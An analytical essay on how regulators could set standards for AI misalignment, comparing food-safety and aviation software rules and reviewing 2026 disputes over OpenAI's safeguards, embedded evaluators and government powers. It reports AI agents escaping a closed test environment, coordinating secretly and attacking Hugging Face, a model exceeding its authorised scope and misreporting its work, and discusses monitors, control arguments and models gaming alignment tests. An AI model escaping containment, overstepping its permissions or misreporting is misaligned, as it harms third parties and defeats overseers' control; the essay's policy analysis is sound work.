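The five-step argument begins with the claim that a standard needs an agreed way to tell whether a developer meets it. This is hard to dispute, because a requirement that nobody can check can't be enforced. But a standard could require something other than alignment, such as an isolated training environment or a particular kind of record, and an inspector could check either without learning anything about the model's goals.

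American meat inspectors had a comparable problem in the 1990s. They examined carcasses by sight and smell, and could not reliably detect microbes that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to find the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this case to explain how a government can regulate a danger that it can't easily measure.

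### What a rule can fix

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, while a management-based rule requires the firm to plan how it will reach a public goal. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes another approach, in which the applicant must present an explicit safety argument and the evidence for it, as in a safety case. Rules on misalignment could take any of these forms.

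| What the rule fixes | What a rule on misalignment might require | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | The model attempts serious sabotage less than once in a billion hours of work | Test results and incident records, neither of which could confirm so low a rate |
| A design | No model can change the code that trains its successor until a person approves the change | Access settings, the approval log, and whether an unapproved change fails |
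| A management process | The developer lists the ways its model could do severe harm, sets a control and a limit for each, and acts when a limit is breached | The plan, the records, and whether staff followed the plan |
| Evidence and argument | The developer argues that severe sabotage is unlikely and gives the error rate of every test it relies on | Whether the argument covers the known routes to harm, and whether someone else gets the same error rates |

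Of the rules in this table, only the outcome rule needs a test of alignment, and other outcome rules would not need one. Coglianese and Lazer say that a performance-based rule is workable if the regulator can cheaply measure either the result or a proxy closely correlated with it. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without putting a detector on the chimney. Nobody has such a proxy for hidden goals. xAI's limit on dishonesty was an outcome rule that used a benchmark score as a proxy, but a low score on that benchmark is weak evidence about whether a model would commit sabotage.

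A regulator could set a required result for the safeguards instead. It might require monitoring to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts by an agent that testers have trained or told to make them. If monitors caught about 60 varied attempts in a row, the developer could claim that catch rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. As in any control argument, the attacker would have to match the model's skill. A model might hold back when playing the attacker, so testers would also want to use human experts and specially trained models. They would not need to know whether the ordinary model had a dangerous goal.

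To choose between types of rule, Coglianese and Lazer consider how easily the government can measure results, and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. If results are easy to measure, a performance-based rule is usually enough. If firms use similar, stable technology, the regulator can prescribe that technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firms know much more than the regulator about what would work.

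Misalignment mostly belongs in that last category, because the result is hard to measure and developers change their methods with each generation of models. But some parts of the problem vary much less. Every developer that tests a model's hacking skills has to keep it off the public internet, and can do so with ordinary network engineering. A design rule that required testers to confirm the isolation before each run could have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be offline.

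### The meat-plant method in an AI company

The food rules can be applied to AI fairly directly. Under these rules, a "critical control point" is a place where a food plant can eliminate or reduce a hazard, and the plant must write down what it will do if it breaches a limit.

In an AI company, one hazard might be that a model working on training code plants a weakness in its successor. The control point would be the review before the company accepts the code. The limit might require reviewers to catch at least 19 of every 20 flaws that a separate team plants each month. If they caught fewer, the company would stop models from writing training code until the rate recovered, and staff would again review all the code accepted since the last good result. An inspector could read the records and independently plant a few flaws, much as food inspectors collect their own samples.

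The food regulations let each firm choose its own limits. Under a similar rule for AI, one developer could choose a 95% catch rate and another 50%, and both would have a plan. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum rate, but it then needs some basis for the number.

Regulators also have to decide whether firms must carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, without requiring them to follow the plans or publish them. They warn that firms probably won't carry out costly plans in ways that advance the public goal if a management-based rule doesn't make them take that goal seriously. For an AI developer, the costly part might be delaying a release.

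### How aviation dealt with failures too rare to test

Aircraft regulators already certify software for a level of safety that tests can't demonstrate. Under American and European rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". In the official guidance, this means that the failure is not expected to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. The guidance also gives a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour as an aid to judgment.

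Rushby shows one way to arrive at that figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight-hours. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are 100 such failures to prevent:

10,000,000 hours × 100 possible failures = 1,000,000,000

So each kind of failure must happen less than once in a billion hours if none is to be expected over the fleet's life.

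Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how much testing it would take to confirm such figures. A system that fails once per billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. The paper uses a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to show a failure, ten copies 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

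Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead fix bugs one at a time and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. They quote the statistician Bev Littlewood, who pointed out that even if a system reached that reliability, its makers could not confirm it in an acceptable time.

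Getting enough copies to test is less of an obstacle for AI. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive aircraft system, but a developer can copy a model at will. A million copies would accumulate ten billion hours of testing in about 14 months.

But copying also multiplies the hours a model spends in service. By the rule of three, a developer that wanted 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe over a model's whole service life was below 1% would need about 300 times as many hours of testing without a catastrophe as the model would spend in service. If customers ran a million copies for a year, testers would have to run 300 million copies for a year, in situations like the ones customers would create. An outcome rule at this level is as impractical for AI as it was for aircraft.

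### What DO-178C requires instead

Aviation dealt with this by specifying how carefully developers build and check the software. The guidance is called DO-178, and the current edition, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ‘78*). The amount of work it requires depends on what would happen if the system failed, as SAE's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. The developer assigns the system to one of five categories, from "Catastrophic" to "No Effect", and each category corresponds to a level of assurance, from A for the most dangerous failures down to E.

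The previous edition, which DO-178C mostly supplements, has 66 objectives. Rushby reports that level A software has to meet all 66, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28. The objectives cover things like written requirements, reviews, tests and records that link each requirement to its code and tests. For some objectives, people outside the development team have to do the checking. Developers can largely choose how to meet the objectives.

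An inspector can check all of this, but it isn't obvious why it should make failures rare. The safety target is a rate of failure, whereas the objectives concern whether the code is correct, and a developer of more dangerous software simply does more of them. Rushby bridges the gap with an idea from earlier work by Littlewood and others. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Then:

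P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear plants rely only on the second term. They assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1, and require enough random testing to show that it fails fewer than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If they accepted that careful development gave at least a 90% chance of perfection, testing would only have to show fewer than one failure in 100. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on careful development to make imperfection unlikely.

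The same split works for harm from a hidden dangerous goal:

P(catastrophe from a hidden goal) = P(hidden goal) × P(catastrophe, given a hidden goal)

A standard for AI can adopt the nuclear approach sooner than the aviation approach. Under the nuclear approach, it would set the first term to 1 and require a control argument, which assumes the worst about the model's goals. The aviation approach would require a list of training practices that make a hidden goal unlikely, and nobody yet knows what belongs on that list. The nuclear approach doesn't carry over perfectly, though. The demands on a reactor's protection software don't depend on any goal of the software, so random tests represent them fairly well. But a hostile model could wait to act until the safeguards were weakest, so testers would have to look for that moment too.

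### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation standards had time to mature. Rushby writes that generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart and resemble one another, so rules based on experience with the last generation mostly suit the next. The industry investigates accidents thoroughly and uses the lessons to revise its guidance. It issued the first DO-178 in 1982 and needed more than five years to produce DO-178C. Frontier AI developers replace their best models within months, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

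Flight software also has detailed requirements that engineers can trace to particular pieces of code. An AI developer can write a specification of how its model should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but no engineer can point to the weights that implement a given sentence of it. The main way to check the model against its specification is therefore to test it, and aviation needed its approach because testing alone was not enough.

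Requirements can be wrong even when the code is traceable to them. Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. At the time, investigators had not attributed any passenger crash to software. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software followed its dangerous specification and acted on false readings from a single sensor.

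The most important difference for misalignment is that aircraft software does not react to being tested. Given the same inputs and internal state, an autopilot program does the same thing in a laboratory as in flight, but an AI model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Aviation regulators also do not certify software by itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft and engines, because many dangers come from unexpected interactions between parts that seem separate. A frontier model is used in thousands of products with different tools and permissions, so a certificate for the model alone could miss dangers that come from its interactions with the rest of a product.

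These differences weaken the case for copying DO-178C, but aviation's experience also shows that a standard doesn't have to wait for a validated method. Rushby concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, though nobody knows exactly how well, or why. He thinks the companies' experience, caution and safety culture may deserve some of the credit. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that people know little about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. So regulators adopted a standard whose effect nobody had measured, and came to trust it as the safety record grew. AI regulators could do the same for ordinary failures, which would show up in the record, but they can't wait for the record to reveal a rare catastrophe.

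### Simple controls around a complicated model

One technique from aviation does suit AI. Rushby recommends a separate monitor that checks a few safety properties while the main system runs. If the main system violates one, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the main system's output. The monitor can be far simpler than the main system, so engineers have a realistic chance of making it perfect.

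A perfect barrier would also work against a hostile model, since it would have no flaws to exploit. A small program might block every network connection outside an approved list. If there is a 1% chance that the program has an exploitable flaw and a 10% chance that the model tries to get past it, the chance of a breach is at most 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, even if the model would find any flaw that existed. This assumes that the two chances are unrelated, which would not be true if the model had helped to write the program.

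Many of the barriers around a model are ordinary software, so a regulator could apply something close to DO-178C to them today. But even a barrier that meets its requirement perfectly is inadequate if the requirement is wrong. A network filter, for example, doesn't stop a model from sabotaging code it has permission to edit. Detecting such sabotage takes judgment, and developers often use other AI models to do it. There is no more reason to assume that these monitors are perfect than to assume that the model they monitor is.

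### What existing rules require on loss of control

The main laws on frontier AI are mostly management-based. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a duty both to plan and to carry out the plan, so it is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework records its protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" under the Act.

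Developers can use the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The chapter is also built around a document that the developer writes. According to OpenAI's summary, this document describes how the company will "assess and mitigate systemic risks". OpenAI uses one framework for both sets of rules. It covers how the company identifies and analyses risks, decides whether to accept them, applies safeguards and responds to incidents, and who is responsible. These elements are close to those that Coglianese and Lazer list for a management plan.

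OpenAI's promise to document why it accepts a risk also requires it to give evidence and argument. An inspector could check that the document exists, covers loss of control and matches the underlying test results. The inspector would find it harder to judge whether the conclusion is right, because the framework gives no figure for "appropriate safety margins" for loss of control.

Aviation rules set a tolerable probability for each severity of failure. OpenAI's framework gives numbers for severity, since its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, but it describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". Two companies could therefore agree on what counts as a catastrophe and still accept very different chances of causing one.

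Even the definitions of catastrophe vary. OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the document it wrote for the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term in a plain sense, to mean things such as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic covers SB 53's specific thresholds in a separate document.

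Standards bodies have also produced management rules. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary guide to a similar process. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting standards mainly for the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. None of these specifies what result a model would need to pass a test for hidden goals.

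Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing ISO standards on AI risk mainly address narrow systems, and that most AI standards of this kind predate frontier models. Established risk management starts by defining what a product is for, who will use it and where its boundaries are. This is manageable for a system that reads X-rays, but much harder for a model that can do office work, write malware and train another model.

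Standards are more developed for information security than for frontier risk, and OpenAI's descriptions of its own practices reflect the difference. OpenAI says that ISO 42001 and the NIST framework "inform" its approach to frontier risk. It says that its information security programme is aligned with ISO 27001 and several related standards, and it cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Securing a model's weights is also technically difficult, but the industry has an established way for outsiders to check part of the work.

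### Objections to rules without a test of alignment

A company might fill in every form without becoming any safer. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this danger as "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Rules like DO-178C have a related weakness. Rushby warns that because the argument behind them is usually unwritten, an unusual system may pass by meeting the standard's evidence requirements without anyone noticing that some part of it was examined too lightly.

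This objection applies most strongly to management rules, and a partial remedy is to draw some of the evidence from events that the company doesn't control. If an inspector plants ten flaws in a code-review process and the reviewers miss seven, the inspector will see the problem however good the paperwork is. Safety engineers prefer to build the safety argument while it can still change the design, so an inspector could also ask which decisions the argument changed. If it changed none, it was probably written to justify decisions already made.

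A fixed test creates a different problem, because developers can train their models to pass it, even without intending to cheat. Suppose a test catches a misaligned model half the time, and a developer retrains and retests the model after each failure. If retraining leaves the misalignment in place and each result is independent, the chance of at least one pass in four tries is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The detection rate therefore falls from 50% to about 6%.

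This is a good reason not to build a standard around a published alignment test. A standard could reduce the effect by requiring developers to report every failure and explain what they changed, and by letting testers replace the scenarios. Tests of safeguards are less affected. If a developer trains its monitors to catch more planted sabotage, the monitors will often improve. They may become specialised in the kinds of sabotage that testers plant, but testers can detect this with a new set of attacks. A model that has learned to look good in alignment tests, however, may also look good in new ones.

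Critics also worry that an early standard will entrench weak methods. Rushby considers standards slow, conservative and sometimes a barrier to better techniques. American rules on hazardous chemicals are similarly slow. According to Coglianese and Lazer, they require firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. A frontier developer would release several generations of models between audits.

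The usual answer is to allow alternatives. The FAA accepts DO-178B as "a means, but not the only means" of getting approval, and a developer can propose another method if it serves the purpose of the objective it replaces. This is difficult in practice because the guidance doesn't always state that purpose. For example, engineers working on level A software must write tests from the requirements and show that they exercise the code's branches to a demanding degree. Rushby explains that, besides making testing thorough, this rule forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A substitute that only ensured thorough testing would lose both of the other benefits.

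A rule that monitors must be able to read a model's written reasoning would raise the same issue. Written reasoning can help stop sabotage in progress, and it also gives investigators a record and some evidence of motive. A developer might propose replacing it with a detector that reads the model's activations. The detector might stop sabotage just as well but leave investigators without a written record. A regulator could judge the proposal properly only if the rule listed all three purposes.

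Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards at all, arguing that a safety case is valuable because it is flexible, specific to its context and revised throughout a system's life. This reasoning is persuasive for a safety case as a whole, but not for every part of it. A regulator can let developers argue in their own way and still require a measured error rate for any test they cite.

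In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) identifies the opposite risk, that a standard omits a useful practice because not everyone can do it. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. A sensible rule for AI would require developers to measure what they can, such as the catch rate of a monitor, and explain why they couldn't measure the rest.

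The hardest objection to answer is that a rule requiring only a strong argument is easiest to meet for developers who set a low bar for what counts as strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may set that bar very differently, and says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their "standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom.

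Regulators could narrow these differences, but not remove them, by prescribing the questions a case must answer, the error rates it must report and the minimum performance of particular safeguards. Two competent reviewers could still read the same complete case and disagree on whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and no existing standard would resolve their disagreement.

### What regulators could require now

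Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk into three groups: those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it. The last group is the obvious place to start. Several requirements seem ready for a shared standard:

- Before a test or training run that should be isolated, the developer confirms the isolation by trying to break it.
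- The developer logs what its models do in training, testing and internal work, and keeps the logs where the models can't alter them.
- Monitors catch a minimum share of planted sabotage, and a capable attacker repeats the test for each new model.
- The developer plans for each known route to severe harm, sets limits in advance, and restricts the model when a limit is breached.
- Any argument that a model is safe includes the error rates of its tests, where known, and the changes that would make the argument invalid.

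Developers already do some of this or plan to. Anthropic's policy includes a goal called "eyes on everything", which is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including misconduct by people and by models. But Anthropic ties this goal to models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of a top research team. Logging doesn't depend on advances in alignment research, so a standard could require it much earlier.

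The minimum catch rate would be partly arbitrary at first. Aviation's figure of one in a billion also came from a rough calculation, and regulators have kept it even though modern fleets are far larger than those used in the calculation. A rough shared number would at least prevent one developer from choosing 50% while another chose 95%.

Other requirements have to wait for auditing methods with known error rates. A regulator can't yet limit the probability that a model has a coherent dangerous goal, because nobody could show that a developer had met the limit. It also can't certify a training process the way aviation regulators certify software development without evidence that the process makes such goals less likely.

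A pass in an alignment assessment also shouldn't yet entitle a developer to weaken its safeguards. Aviation engineers use the term "certification credit" for relief from an older requirement that they earn by using a new method. A standard for AI could start by giving no credit for alignment and introduce it gradually as the assessment methods were validated. If the tolerable risk were one in 1,000 and the developer got no credit, its safeguards would have to work against a hostile model 99.9% of the time. If validated evidence then showed that the chance of a hidden goal was below 10%, 99% would be enough.

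This order of work can last only until a model reaches OpenAI's highest loss-of-control tier. Monitoring can't reliably catch a model on that tier, so the model could not pass a rule based on catch rates. Its developer would have to keep it away from anything it could seriously damage, or would need validated evidence of alignment, which nobody has yet.

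## Who decides whether the evidence is good enough

When reviewers disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, someone has to decide. Step 4 of the argument is that, without a standard, the developer alone decides. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 largely fits this. The company interpreted its own disputed rules, chose when to pause training, and cancelled a launch for reasons it explained only in general terms. Outsiders criticised these decisions but had little part in making them.

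### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. At that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity safeguards as a layered system for disrupting "threat actors", meaning people who would misuse the model.

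The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards. That could violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both positions. The Midas Project thinks the High rating alone triggers the safeguards. OpenAI says they are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The framework does mention autonomy in that entry, but the two sides disagree over whether the phrase explains why a developer needs the safeguards or limits when it needs them.

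OpenAI conceded that the rule's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right whichever reading is better, because a company that interprets its rule in the document announcing the model will look as if it chose the interpretation to suit the launch.

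OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It concluded that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, relying on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out autonomy, as it did for cybersecurity, it might well have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

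The evidence in the system card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage operations run by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research scored it 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so its tests did not measure long-range autonomy or the model's inclinations.

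SB 53 gives the state a say in disputes like this one. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. If it sued, a court could decide what OpenAI's rule meant, and the penalties could run into millions of dollars. But the court would be enforcing a rule that OpenAI wrote, and a developer that lost such a case could rewrite its rule before its next launch. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as basically requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

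### The attack on Hugging Face

The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to the company's first account, reported by Nolan in Fortune that month, the models escaped a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test. METR later investigated and disputed that motive. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

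Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

The attack weakened OpenAI's February defence of its position. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly operated by themselves for days, so both conditions in the company's reading of the rule seemed to be met. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now.

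Critics also thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold, which would oblige OpenAI to halt their development. Johnston thought the models met it on a plain reading of the definition, but he noted that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

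OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it thought the models had met the standard. It promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, and said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. According to Mowshowitz, the company wrote in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

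OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing, and the decision was probably sensible. But under the framework, whether OpenAI must halt depends on a model's capability. To the extent that misalignment caused the pause, OpenAI was using its own judgment about a risk for which it had no threshold, and it could use the same judgment to decide when to resume.

By November, OpenAI was describing precautions against misalignment throughout a model's life. It keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. If OpenAI follows this approach consistently, the February dispute over what triggers the safeguards will matter less. Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the tests and monitoring were good enough.

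### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. This is the clearest public case of a developer holding back a model because of its alignment results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

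According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", where an AI stops before it has finished a task, but it would also carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A model that asks before every step stays within its limits but is little use, so setting a standard for this behaviour means choosing how much usefulness to give up.

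OpenAI's public explanation did not include a figure for that bar, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions. OpenAI does not seem to require each new model to be at least as good as the last on every measure, because its later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Perhaps the decline was smaller, or improvements elsewhere outweighed it. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same bar to both releases.

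The standard was also about full compliance. OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work, so outsiders can learn little from the decision about how the company would judge evidence on whether a model has a hidden goal.

Still, the decision is evidence against the most cynical version of step 4, in which a developer's judgment always favours release. OpenAI gave up a major product shortly before its developer conference. But outsiders can see when a company cancels a launch, not when it releases a model that barely met its standard.

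### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI promised to match the arrangement and made its agreement with Apollo in November.

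In both cases the company invites the evaluators, who can publish their findings but can't veto a release. A published warning could still put some pressure on the company. If Apollo wrote that it could not support a claim about OpenAI's models, customers and regulators would probably ask why OpenAI was continuing. This pressure is weaker if the report comes out after the release.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He argues that a million documents are no more useful to auditors than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He and the law professor Lilian Edwards also worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will become part of its culture and find it harder to criticise the company. So the contact that helps auditors understand a company may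 also make them less willing to embarrass it. Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new group would have to learn how the company works.

Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one. The ban on redacting unfavourable findings helps, but some findings will be both unfavourable and proprietary. If evaluators discovered that a training method made a model deceptive, Anthropic could have a legitimate reason to hide the method. Readers would then depend on the evaluators being free to say they had found something important that they could not describe.

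In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request an external review of its Risk Reports and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a sympathetic reviewer, though the company still proposes the candidates.

A competitor can also check a developer's models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their own misalignment tests, including tests for self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. Each company had the skill to find faults in the other's models and some reason to report them. But the models were already public, so the tests came too late to influence their release. METR's risk report of early 2026 covered several developers, so readers can compare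 them without allowing for differences between reviewers.

### What OpenAI reports, and when

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes how the company will investigate and disclose misconduct by its models. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but sets no deadline for large investigations.

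A large investigation can involve notifying third parties, and OpenAI reasonably doesn't want to publish details that would help attackers. But the most serious incidents are likely to need this kind of investigation. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have needed one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore promises prompt disclosure of minor failures but not of the kind that drew the most criticism.

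OpenAI published its first six reports on the same day, covering behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Yet The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one incident, in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, to October 2025. OpenAI may have noticed the incident late, but the public still learned about it eleven months after it happened.

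These reports help outsiders understand how models fail, but not how often. OpenAI warns against treating them as evidence of frequency. Since staff choose which cases to flag and senior staff choose which to disclose, six reports could mean there were six incidents or many more. An outside reviewer could help by examining a random sample of the cases OpenAI decided not to publish.

OpenAI presents the framework as a first step towards an industry standard, and plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, OpenAI also said in the announcement that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. It added that decisions about further development should draw on evidence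 that outsiders can examine. OpenAI's stated view of what should happen is therefore closer to its critics' view than its own practice suggests.

### What governments can require

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

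Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes a similar arrangement, in which developers grade their own work and also write the standards for grading it. Under the Accord, an outside evaluator does the grading, but the companies still write the standards.

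Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise while one hired a demanding evaluator with wide access and the other paid a firm to review a few controls that the firm had helped to design. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but her description of the Accord is accurate.

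The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

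These powers contradict step 4 as a claim about who can decide, because the Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's judgment that its model is safe, even though no test of alignment exists. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would often be acting after the release. Its powers also mainly cover models on the European market, so it is less clear what it could do about an unreleased model being tested in California, such as the one that helped to attack Hugging Face.

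American states have fewer tools of this kind. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but only after the breach. A law that requires audits, like Illinois's, at least prevents the developer from going without one, but the developer can still choose the auditor unless the law provides for someone else to do so. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. A public register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but even good auditors would still lack an accepted way to test for misalignment.

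| Check | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can examine | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | At Anthropic, roughly what its risk teams see; at OpenAI, model checkpoints and training data | Publish findings, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | OpenAI's own staff do the review | Incidents that employees flag | Recommend or approve disclosure |
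| White House Accord | The developer | Whatever the developer and evaluator agree on | Report to a committee of the company's board |
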